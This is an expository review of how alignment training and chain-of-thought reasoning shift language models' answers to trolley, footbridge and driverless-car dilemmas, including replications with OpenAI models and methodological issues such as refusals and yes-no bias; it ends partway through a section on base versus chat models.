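# How Alignment Training and Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Change Language Models' Answers to Moral Dilemmas

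## Training stages, moral dilemmas and what counts as a utilitarian answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers usually study the moral outlook a model expresses by giving it a dilemma, a short story in which every available action harms someone. Answers differ between models, and between versions of a single model that had the same early training but different later training. They can also change when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

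### From base model to reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the model's parameters so that each token becomes probable given the tokens before it. They minimize the sum, over every position t in the text, of −log p(token t | all earlier tokens). The result is a base model. Nobody has yet marked any of its answers as good or bad, but the text it learned from is full of moral argument. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, point out that these systems acquire their moral sense implicitly, through training data and optimization, rather than from programmed moral rules. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, suggest that the relevant data are the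 various moral outlooks from which people discuss dilemmas online. On this view, a base model's verdict, meaning the option it chooses, is whatever would most plausibly come next in a text of the kind the prompt resembles.

All training after this point is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect instructions, pair each with the response the model should give, and train the model on the responses with the same next-token objective. People write some of these examples, and other models generate many more. SFT could change a model's moral verdicts in two ways. First, it teaches the model to answer questions, whereas a base model might have continued the dilemma's story. Second, if the examples include replies to ethical questions, the model learns to imitate their conclusions or their reluctance to reach one.

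In most pipelines, the next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, on human comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For each pair, it minimizes −log σ(β[Δ₁ − Δ₂]), where Δ₁ is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred response since the stage began, Δ₂ is the same quantity for the rejected response, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty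 for drift.

Training on people's comparisons of responses may change a model's answers to trolley problems even if those people never see one. If they favour replies that avoid endorsing violence, the model may become less likely to endorse killing one person to save five. If they favour direct answers over lectures, it may become more likely to pick a side. The direction of the change depends on the data and is hard to predict. A chat model is a model that has gone through post-training for conversation, in the form its developer releases to users.

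A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought (text in which it works through the question) before it answers. The typical method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) breaks into two workloads: a generator that produces attempts at a problem and a trainer that updates the model according to how the attempts scored. A program can score the attempts by matching a mathematical answer or running code. These rewards don't depend on whether an answer is morally right, so any effect on moral verdicts would be a side effect. For instance, a model that has practised on thousands of problems with numerical answers might treat a dilemma as another counting problem.

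That effect is hard to isolate in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which the company trained from a base model with no SFT and only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. For the full R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers began with a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, returned to SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 and an ordinary chat model have therefore both had preference training, but on different data, so a difference between their verdicts may not come from reasoning alone.

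Developers do not all use the same order, either. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines several open models whose developers published a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage:

| Model line | Stages after the base model |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
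| OLMo 3 7B Think | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | reinforcement learning only |

The three OLMo 3 lines start from the same base model and are trained differently, but both Think and Instruct have seen written-out reasoning, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the Instruct line, which its developers built for conversation, also went through the SFT stage on reasoning examples, because that stage improved its mathematics and code without making its replies longer.

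### The trolley, the footbridge and the driverless car

Most of the dilemmas that researchers give models are based on two trolley cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing next to a large stranger on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing the stranger in front of it. In both cases, the choice is between one death and five. Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* describes a consensus among philosophers and experimental participants that diverting the trolley is acceptable and pushing the stranger is not.

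The largest cross-cultural study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), complicates the second half of that. It drew on some 70,000 responses to an online version. Averaged over countries, 81% of participants accepted the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The participants were volunteers, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men, so the 51% may well be too high for the general public. In every country, more participants accepted the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case, but acceptance rates varied widely, with participants in the United States much more willing to sacrifice than those in China or Japan. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* mentions a further study in 45 countries with broadly similar results. Whether a model answers the footbridge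 case "like a human" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with.

Two differences between the switch and footbridge cases could explain the gap. The stranger's death in the footbridge case is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would be saved even if that track were empty. Pushing someone also takes personal force, which pulling a lever does not. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a third case, the loop, that helps to separate these features. The side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there, so that person is a means of saving the five but nobody has to push anyone. Awad and colleagues found 72% acceptance for the loop, nine points below the switch and twenty-one above the footbridge. On those figures, the distinction between means and side effects explains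 the smaller part of the gap, but the test is imperfect because many people cannot decide whether the death in the loop case is intended.

The distinction does appear outside trolley problems. Fränken and colleagues wrote scenarios with mild harms, such as a renovation that closes a popular park for a while, and varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Their 100 human participants judged the harm somewhat less permissible when it was a means. The chat models GPT-4 and Claude-2 showed the same tendency.

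Philosophers describe these cases as conflicts between deontological and utilitarian judgments. A deontological judgment appeals to duties, rights or rules, such as a rule against using a person as a tool. Utilitarian theories judge an act by its outcome for everyone. Researchers who study language models call an answer utilitarian when the model chooses the option that saves more people or does less total harm.

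The Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars, uses a different format. A driverless car's brakes have failed, and it must kill one of two groups. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned the website's pictures into text. In one example, the car can carry on and kill three elderly people who are crossing against the signal (Case 1), or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy (Case 2). The model must name a case, so this is a forced choice, meaning a question with a fixed set of allowed answers. Takemoto randomly generated 50,000 such scenarios, varying nine attributes that include species, age, sex, social status, obedience to the law and the number of people in each group. He estimated how much each attribute changes the probability that a character survives, averaged over the other attributes.

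Only one of those nine attributes measures willingness to save the greater number. The car has no brakes and will hit somebody whatever the model answers, so saving more people never requires using a bystander's body to stop it. Results from the two formats are therefore not interchangeable, because a model could spare the larger group every time in the Moral Machine and still refuse to push the stranger off the bridge without contradicting itself.

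### Deliberation and utilitarian judgment

Greene offers a psychological explanation for why people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently. The thought of pushing a man to his death at close quarters sets off a quick, alarm-like emotional response. The thought of pulling a lever does not, which leaves people free to weigh harms against benefits. He generalizes this into what is often called the dual-process account, in which emotion tends to drive deontological judgments, while judgments in favour of the best outcome come from slower processes more likely to involve real reasoning. He does not think the division is absolute, and allows that all moral judgment may have some emotional component.

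If that is right, giving people time to think should make them more utilitarian, and distracting them should make them less so. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* describes an experiment in which participants read dilemmas while digits scrolled across the screen. Some had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared, and this extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments, as the account predicts.

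Evidence from the wider literature is much weaker. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with about 14,000 participants, in which experimenters had either encouraged deliberation or hindered it. The average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12), just short of statistical significance. Small studies with results against the theory also seemed to be missing from the published literature. One standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02, and another, which tends to over-correct, moved it to −0.11. The effect was also tiny (0.03) in studies that used dilemmas like the footbridge, where the theory should do best.

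So the human finding behind the question about reasoning models is weaker than its reputation suggests. The question is still worth asking. Pfeffer and colleagues raised it again when they found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than the company's GPT-4o, and writing out a chain of thought might shift a model's verdicts in either direction, whatever happens in people. But it would be a mistake to treat such a shift as something psychology had led us to expect.

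Greene also argues that if deontological judgments come from alarm-like emotional responses that evolved long ago, this may cast doubt on deontology as a theory. Kamm (2009), in *Neuroscience and Moral Reasoning*, objects that the involvement of more emotional areas of the brain does not make a judgment inferior. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, makes a related objection. Either the argument moves straight from the emotional or evolved origin of an intuition to its unreliability, which does not follow, or it relies on a prior view that the intuition responds to morally irrelevant features, in which case the brain scans add nothing to the argument. Much the same objection applies to models. If a model refuses to push the stranger when it answers at once but agrees to push him after two pages of reasoning, the comparison shows how the reasoning changed the verdict.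 The length of the reasoning does not settle the ethical question of whether the second verdict is better.

Greene explicitly classifies judgments by their conclusions, so a judgment counts as characteristically utilitarian if utilitarian theory would easily justify it, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that using the word this way invites a serious misreading. Utilitarianism is distinctive because it tells us to maximize welfare and to count everyone's welfare equally, strangers and family alike. A person can accept sacrificing one to save five without believing either of these things, since ordinary morality already holds that numbers matter and that a grave enough emergency can override a rule against harm. Someone who gives up that rule may also keep all the others, and Kahane cites evidence that people who drop it in these dilemmas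 are no more likely than others to drop, for example, rules about lying.

More direct evidence comes from *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, which reports that willingness to sacrifice one person had either no relation or a negative one to signs of impartial concern, such as readiness to give money to people in poor countries. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, applies the caveat to language models, for which "utilitarian" may overstate what a yes to the trolley question measures. This seems right, since a model might endorse pulling the lever because the trolley problem is famous and most discussions of it endorse doing so. To find out whether anything like impartial concern lay behind the answer, one would have to ask about other things, such as charity and favouritism, and see whether the answers were consistent. "Utilitarian verdict" is therefore best used only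 to name the option a model chooses.

### Verdicts, rationales, consistency and non-answers

Besides a model's verdict, a study can measure its rationale, the moral consideration that the model states in its reasoning or explanation. The rationale may not match the verdict. Takemoto noticed that PaLM 2, a Google model, had a slight tendency to save the smaller group, and asked it why. It usually replied that fewer people would die, which was false. It often gave the same reason in scenarios with equal numbers on both sides. People also give false reasons for their choices. Greene recalls an experiment in which shoppers praised the knit and elasticity of the tights they had picked from a row of identical pairs, when in fact they preferred the right-hand side of the display. Counting stated reasons therefore shows how a model justifies its choices, but researchers need further evidence to show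 that those reasons produced the choices.

Consistency is whether a model gives the same verdict on questions that ought to have the same answer. Researchers can test it by repeating a prompt word for word, describing the scene afresh, swapping the order of the options, or reversing what "yes" and "no" stand for. When Himmelreich reversed their meanings, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still answered "yes" to the trolley problem, a sign of yes–no bias (favouring one answer word whatever it means). With only one wording, the model's answers would have looked like firm support for pulling the lever. High agreement under one prompt is therefore very weak evidence of consistency in this sense.

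Some replies are non-answers, in which the model either refuses or discusses the dilemma without choosing. Pfeffer and colleagues categorise refusals and evasive discussion separately, and remark that the evasive replies may acknowledge real ambiguity. In Himmelreich's experiments, however, the same model that dodged "Should I pull the lever?" gave a clear yes when he asked whether pulling it was morally permissible, which suggests that the wording had triggered a safety behaviour. He concludes that researchers should analyse non-answers rather than simply exclude them, but that a non-answer is not evidence of a model's position on the moral question.

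Excluding non-answers can greatly change the measured utilitarian rate. Suppose a researcher puts the switch case to a model 100 times and gets 30 yeses, 20 noes and 50 non-answers. The utilitarian rate is 30% of all replies but 60% of the replies that give a verdict. The first rate measures how often a user would hear "yes", and the second measures how the model's verdicts divide when it gives one. Using the 60% to estimate what the model would choose if it always had to choose assumes that the non-answers would have split like the rest. That forced-choice rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all 50 had been noes, to 80%, if all had been yeses. If post-training then only stopped the model from refusing, so that it gave 60 yeses and 40 noes, the first rate would double and the second would not change. A paper that included only one of these rates could report either a utilitarian shift or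 no change, depending on which it used.

Takemoto excluded every reply that did not clearly pick a case. This removed almost none of PaLM 2's replies and about 5% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a fifth of those from the smaller of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. The larger Llama 2 chat model gave a valid answer in roughly 0% of cases, so he left it out, which limits his comparison to models that usually picked a case.

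### Reading an answer from a base model

Base models pose a separate problem because they have not been trained to follow instructions. Given the trolley problem and a request for a yes or no, a base model may instead write a second dilemma or the rest of a philosophy exam. Relying on the text it generates would therefore produce many non-answers unrelated to moral reluctance.

Researchers can get around this by reading the model's token probabilities instead of having it write an answer. They follow the dilemma and question with a fixed prefix such as "Answer:" and look at the probability the model assigns to each candidate for the next token. Suppose "Yes" is the utilitarian answer and gets 0.12, "No" gets 0.08, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.80. The utilitarian share is then 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%. Careful researchers add up the probabilities of each word's variants,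 since "Yes" and "yes" are separate tokens.

As in the invented tally, the ratio leaves something out, here the 80% of the probability that falls on words other than the two answers. A 60% share means much more when the two answer words together hold nearly all the probability than when they hold a fifth of it, so a study should report their combined probability alongside the ratio. The wording of the prefix also matters, because a base model's continuation depends on the kind of document the prefix suggests.

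If a researcher compares a base model with its chat version by reading probabilities from the base model and written replies from the chat model, some of the difference between them may come from the method. Using probabilities for both avoids this problem but hides the chat model's refusals, because a model that would refuse in conversation still assigns some probability to "Yes" after the prefix. With a reasoning model, the prefix also forces an answer before the chain of thought begins, so the researcher measures the verdict the model would have given without it.

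## Comparisons between released models

The most direct way to look for an effect of reasoning on moral verdicts is to give the same dilemma to two released models from the same company, one of them a reasoning model. Pfeffer and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, about five weeks after the version of GPT-4o they used. They sent each model 1,000 separate requests about the switch case and 1,000 about the footbridge case, leaving all settings at their defaults.

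The switch prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" It then told the model to "Answer only with Yes or No" and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt differed only in its opening, "You know the Footbridge Dilemma. Should I push the person off the bridge?" Neither prompt described the scene, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The researchers asked for the number of deaths to check that it had understood. The table counts evasive replies and refusals separately, as the researchers did.

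| Case and model | Yes | No | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

In both cases o1-mini said yes far more often. On the switch prompt, GPT-4o was if anything less willing than people to divert the trolley. Only 57% of its definite answers were yes, whereas 81% of participants in the 42-country study accepted the sacrifice. Pfeffer and colleagues' claim that GPT-4o's spread of answers on this case is similar to what surveys of people find is therefore doubtful.

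o1-mini's yes rate on the footbridge dilemma depends on whether refusals and evasions are counted. The rate is 40% of all replies, 60% excluding refusals, and 67% excluding both refusals and evasions. GPT-4o's rate is zero in all three cases.

Pfeffer and colleagues suggest that these results may be signs of a "utilitarian turn" in AI. Their main explanation, posed as a question, is that models with stronger logical abilities may lean toward counting lives because respect for personal rights is harder to turn into a calculation. They also ask whether the developers' own ethical views shaped the answers. If the first explanation is right, other companies' reasoning models should shift the same way, but the second gives no particular reason to expect that. The results come from only two models made by one company, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

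They acknowledge that they tested only two dilemmas, with one wording of each, on one company's models, and they describe the article as a call for a much larger research programme. In the abstract, they make the bolder claim of "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances". The 1,000 requests per cell leave no real doubt that the two models differed on these two prompts. But all 1,000 used the same wording, so the sample size doesn't show whether the difference would persist with different wording.

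### A replication with four models

Himmelreich repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the same prompts, the same version of GPT-4o and the same number of requests. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used its closest successor, o3-mini, and added the larger reasoning model o3. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model that Pfeffer and colleagues could have included but did not.

The original contrast reappeared on the switch case. GPT-4o said yes in 30% of its replies, o3-mini in all of them and o3 in 87%. Nearly all of o3's other replies were refusals. But GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning training, said yes in 99%. Himmelreich treats this as inconsistent with the idea that reasoning drives utilitarian verdicts. The model's strong yes–no bias weakens this counterexample. GPT-4o-mini still said yes in 91 of 100 replies when the meanings of yes and no were reversed, so its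 99% may have little to do with the five lives at stake.

The footbridge result did not carry over to the newer models. On the original prompt, 3% of o3-mini's replies were yes, 8% were no and 88.5% were refusals. Definite answers from o1-mini had favoured pushing by about two to one, but those from o3-mini opposed it by more than two to one, and those from o3 by more than three to one. If growing reasoning ability were making OpenAI's models steadily more utilitarian, the later models should favour pushing at least as strongly as o1-mini did. The test is weak for o3-mini because so few of its replies contained a verdict.

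Nine days later, Himmelreich put several wordings of each dilemma to the same models, with 100 requests for each combination of model and wording. Four of the wordings cover both dilemmas:

- The original prompt.
- A reversed prompt, which asks for "No or Yes" and is otherwise the same.
- A described prompt, which sets out the scene in full and doesn't mention a famous problem. It still asks "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?"
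- A neutral prompt, which names the dilemma without describing it and asks whether the act is morally permissible. "Neutral" here means that the question doesn't depend on who is acting.

The table gives the percentage of yes replies, with the percentage of non-answers in brackets where it is above 5%.

| Case and model | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
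| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 |

GPT-4o's yes rate on the switch case rose from 14% to 100% when the prompt described the scene, and to 99% when it asked about permissibility. The change of wording moved GPT-4o's rate by about 85 points, while the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini in the original study was 58 points. On the described and neutral prompts, all four models answered yes at least 94% of the time. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the models' answers to the switch case more decisive and more stable, but not more utilitarian. He suggests that OpenAI's models have a utilitarian default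 on this case. He finds a default more worrying than a turn toward utilitarianism because models would give the same utilitarian answer, whatever the features of the case, to users inclined to defer to them.

### When a refusal looks like a principle

If a researcher counts only how often a model says yes, a refusal looks the same as the deontological judgment that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. The words "Should I...?" may encourage refusals because they ask the model to advise someone who is about to cause a death, and developers train chat models to be careful with such requests. Pfeffer and colleagues attributed o1-mini's footbridge refusals to restrictions on violent content. According to Himmelreich, o1-mini treated the dilemma as a real crisis in 28 of those 1,000 replies and directed the user to mental health resources.

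Himmelreich likewise attributes GPT-4o's non-answers on the switch case to the advisory wording, and not to any objection to pulling the lever.

Himmelreich considers the objection that a refusal can itself be a moral response. A thoughtful person who had to rule in one word on whether to kill somebody might well decline, and training may have taught the model a similar restraint. He replies that GPT-4o often apologized and then discussed the dilemma at length anyway. He adds that its refusal rate on an identical prompt changed markedly within days, which he takes as evidence that OpenAI had changed something in the software around the model.

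I don't think either reply settles the matter.

A person with principled doubts would decline to give a yes or no and then lay out the considerations, so the first observation fits the objection as well as it fits his view. The second counts against a settled conviction only if the change came from outside the model, which he could not confirm. His table contains better evidence, since GPT-4o said yes all 100 times to the described prompt, which still asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. A model with principled reservations about ruling on life and death should have had them there too.

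The same result counts against part of his explanation. If the advisory wording alone triggered non-answers, the prompt that described the scene should have produced some, but it produced none. Non-answers appeared when the prompt used "Should I...?" and named the scene without describing it. The missing description explains some of them, since about 50 of the evasive replies in the 1,000-request sample were mostly requests for more details of the scenario.

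Refusals don't fully explain GPT-4o's low number of yes answers either. If they had only replaced yes answers, nearly all of its remaining answers to the original prompt should have been yes, but 14 were yes and 17 were no. When Himmelreich changed the question to "Should you pull the lever?", non-answers almost vanished, and GPT-4o answered no 59 times and yes 38 times. It therefore sometimes gave a definite non-utilitarian verdict on the switch case. Its verdict depended so heavily on the wording that neither 14% nor 100% is a convincing estimate of its real utilitarian rate.

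### The footbridge case under other wordings

On the footbridge case, GPT-4o answered no at least 97% of the time on every wording, and describing the scene made no difference. When the prompt described the scene, the share of yes answers from the reasoning models rose from 2% to 71% for o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3. Himmelreich regards the original footbridge finding as partially confirmed, since the reasoning models usually endorsed pushing more often than the chat models did, and refusals masked most of that difference under the original prompt.

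Results from the neutral prompt cast doubt on even this. Asked whether pushing was morally permissible, o3 answered yes in only 9% of replies and no in 88%. GPT-4o-mini answered yes in 92%, the highest rate for any model on any footbridge wording. A general tendency to answer yes doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o-mini answered no at least 93% of the time on each of the other three footbridge prompts. Himmelreich says it isn't clear what to make of this model.

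Whether an act is permissible and whether one should do it are different questions, which may help explain the results. GPT-4o-mini's answers are consistent with thinking that pushing is allowed without recommending it, but o3's are not. o3 recommended pushing in 43% of its replies to the described prompt but called it permissible in only 9% of its replies to the neutral one, even though an act that one should do must at least be permissible. The two prompts also differ in whether they describe the scene, so the description could be responsible for the gap. Testing this would require varying the description and the question separately.

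Changing "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" in the prompt lowered o3-mini's refusals from 86% to 52% and raised its "no" answers by the same amount, from 12% to 46%. When the prompt described the scene, the refusals disappeared and most of the replies were "yes". Since the two changes replaced refusals with opposite verdicts, there is good reason not to guess what a model would have said if it hadn't refused. The 60% figure for o1-mini, which leaves out refusals, may therefore not be a good estimate of how that model would have answered if it had always given a verdict.

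The evidence that reasoning affects answers to the footbridge dilemma therefore comes mainly from two reasoning models' replies to the described prompt, 100 from each. Himmelreich did not pre-register the study, and he tested only OpenAI's models.

### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich's replication also found, incidentally, that GPT-4o's answers to the original switch prompt changed within nine days. The model said yes in 30% of 1,000 replies on 5 March 2026 and in 14% of 100 replies on 14 March, although the prompt and the model identifier that OpenAI returned with each reply were the same. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop, because the margin of error for a sample of 100 is at most about ten percentage points, and the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the first session.

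He suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or some other part of the system that serves the model to users. OpenAI's interface returns a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration behind each reply. This code could have helped to check his explanation, but he did not record it.

Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o gave a definite answer. Non-answers rose from 49% to 69%. Among definite answers, the yes share was 59% on the first date and 45% on the second, but the second figure comes from only 31 replies and is consistent with no change. The share was 57% in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, which came from the same version of the model. Across the three samples, the overall yes rate fell from 41.5% to 30% to 14%, which on its own would suggest that GPT-4o was rapidly becoming less utilitarian, although the split between yes and no may have hardly changed.

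### Surveys of more models

Several earlier surveys cover more models or more dilemmas. They don't show a consistent difference between reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) applied Takemoto's earlier method for driverless-car dilemmas to 52 models. A score of 0 means that group size makes no difference to the model's choices, and 1 means that the model always spares the larger group. GPT-4o scored about 0.7, close to the human value. The reasoning model o1 also scored about 0.7, though its high cost limited the test to 5,000 scenarios. o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series, scored close to 1.0. Comparing GPT-4o only with o1-mini would therefore suggest a shift toward utilitarian answers that does not appear in o1. The older GPT-4, a chat model without reasoning training, already scored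 above 0.9.

Their results also show that a model's preferences can change a lot between versions without reasoning training. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured saving the car's passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (+0.7). GPT-3.5's preference for sparing people who obey the law fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to close to zero in later ones. Because ordinary updates can change preferences this much, a large difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini is weak evidence that reasoning was the cause.

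Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini and compared their answers with people's. On average, people chose to intervene 52% of the time, GPT-4 79% and o3-mini 76%, so the reasoning model was no more utilitarian than the chat model. In one dilemma, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. GPT-4 consistently chose to kill the patient, while o3-mini declined in 72% of its 25 runs.

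With an added instruction that human dignity forbids any weighing of lives, o3-mini's intervention rate fell to 13%, but GPT-4's fell only to 70%. If reasoning drew models toward counting lives, one might have expected o3-mini to be harder to steer away from it than GPT-4.

Refusals also complicate this study. GPT-3.5 declined to choose in 24% of its replies, and Engel and colleagues counted these abstentions as decisions not to intervene in their main analysis. Their pooled figures imply that GPT-3.5 intervened in about 54% of all its replies. Excluding the abstentions raises this rate to about 70% and removes much of the apparent difference from GPT-4.

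*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas that involve direct physical harm, as the footbridge dilemma does. The study mainly examined how models' answers change when copies of a model discuss a dilemma together, which made all six models more accepting of such harm. Before the discussions, each model rated the harmful act alone, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, had the highest average, at 3.56, and GPT-4.1, a chat model from OpenAI, had the lowest, at 2.66. All six averages were therefore on the unacceptable side of the scale's midpoint of 4.

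The results for Qwen3, a second reasoning model from the same team, weaken that ranking as evidence for a reasoning effect. Qwen3's ratings did not differ detectably from those of two chat models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, and were lower than those of a third, Gemma 3. The two reasoning models' ratings differed more from each other than Qwen3's did from those of any chat model. The prompt also required every model to write a detailed argument before giving its rating, so the chat models had reasoned too. The comparison therefore concerns the effect of reasoning training but does not show what writing out an argument does by itself.

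*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) examines what sort of utilitarianism chat models express, if any. It uses the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire psychologists developed to separate two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is concern for everyone's welfare even when it requires personal sacrifice, for instance the view that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need. Instrumental harm is willingness to hurt some people to benefit a larger number. Fifteen models rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 7, after reasoning about each one. For each model and attitude, the researchers averaged the ratings over six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the scale. They discarded 5 of the 30 averages because the model's answers were too inconsistent.

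Nine of the 11 models with usable scores for instrumental harm were significantly less accepting of it than the human average of 3.31. Ten of 14 were significantly more favourable to impartial beneficence than the human average of 3.65. GPT-4 was close to the human average on impartial beneficence (3.64) but much more opposed to instrumental harm (2.04). These were all chat models, so the survey doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training. The results support Kahane's caveat about sacrificial dilemmas, since most of these models were more utilitarian than people about impartial beneficence but less so about instrumental harm.

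### Differences other than reasoning

Besides reasoning training, GPT-4o and o1-mini probably differ in size. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, but it sells the "mini" models as smaller ones. On the original switch prompt, all three mini models (o1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini) answered yes at least 99% of the time, with or without reasoning training. The larger models, GPT-4o and o3, answered yes less often. The driverless-car results fit the same pattern, with o1 close to GPT-4o and o1-mini far from both. Size can't explain everything, because o3 was much closer to the small models than to GPT-4o. Still, the original study compared a small reasoning model with a larger chat model, so its results can't show how much of the difference came from size and how much from reasoning training.

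Released models may also differ in their training data and safety training. o1-mini and its successor are both small reasoning models from OpenAI, but o1-mini gave a definite answer to most footbridge requests, while its successor refused nearly nine in ten. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the developers changed the examples of what to refuse, the reward for refusing or a filter outside the model. Himmelreich also could not check whether the models compared the number of lives saved and lost in their reasoning, because OpenAI's interface did not return the chain of thought.

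Testing more released models helps with some of this, but not if the reasoning models are also newer, with later training data and safety policies. None of the models in these studies came out after April 2025, so the results may not hold for current systems. To isolate the effect of a training step, researchers need two versions of a model that differ in that step and as little else as possible. Companies rarely release such pairs of their commercial models, but developers of open models often publish both the base model and the chat model they made from it.

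## Base and chat versions of the same model

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 both as a base model and as a chat model made from it. The two versions have the same architecture and pretraining data, so a difference between their verdicts must come from post-training or from how researchers question them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, used this comparison to trace the source of two biases they had already found in chat models. One is omission bias, a preference for harm from inaction over equal or smaller harm from action. The other is yes–no bias, which in most of their models was a tendency to answer "no". Either bias can make a model look less utilitarian than it is.

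### Three influences on one answer

In the switch and footbridge cases, saving more people requires acting, and in the usual prompts it also requires answering "yes". A "no" could therefore reflect a rule against killing, a preference for inaction, or a preference for the word "no".

Cheung and colleagues varied which option counted as the action. In some of their dilemmas, achieving the greater good requires acting and breaking a moral rule, as on the footbridge. In others, keeping the rule requires acting, and doing nothing does more good. As an invented example of the second pattern, suppose a doctor has promised a dying patient to burn his diaries, which would be valuable to medical researchers. Keeping the promise means burning the diaries, but leaving them on the shelf does more good. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, a related study of how people make decisions, labels the two patterns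 "CBR Action" and "Rule Action", where CBR stands for cost–benefit reasoning. A model that weighs costs and benefits should push the stranger and leave the diaries alone, while one that follows rules should spare the stranger and burn the diaries. A model with a strong omission bias should do nothing in either case.

The researchers also varied the question, so that "yes" sometimes endorsed acting and sometimes endorsed not acting. Combining the two changes gives four versions. The table shows how a hypothetical model would respond to each version if its answers didn't depend on which option does more good. The model starts with a 50% chance of answering "yes". A bias toward "no" lowers that chance by 10 points on every question, and a bias toward inaction shifts it 15 points toward whichever answer means doing nothing.

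| Option that does more good | Question | Chance of "yes" | Utilitarian verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Should I act? | 25% | 25% |
| Acting | Should I refrain from acting? | 55% | 45% |
| Doing nothing | Should I act? | 25% | 75% |
| Doing nothing | Should I refrain from acting? | 55% | 55% |

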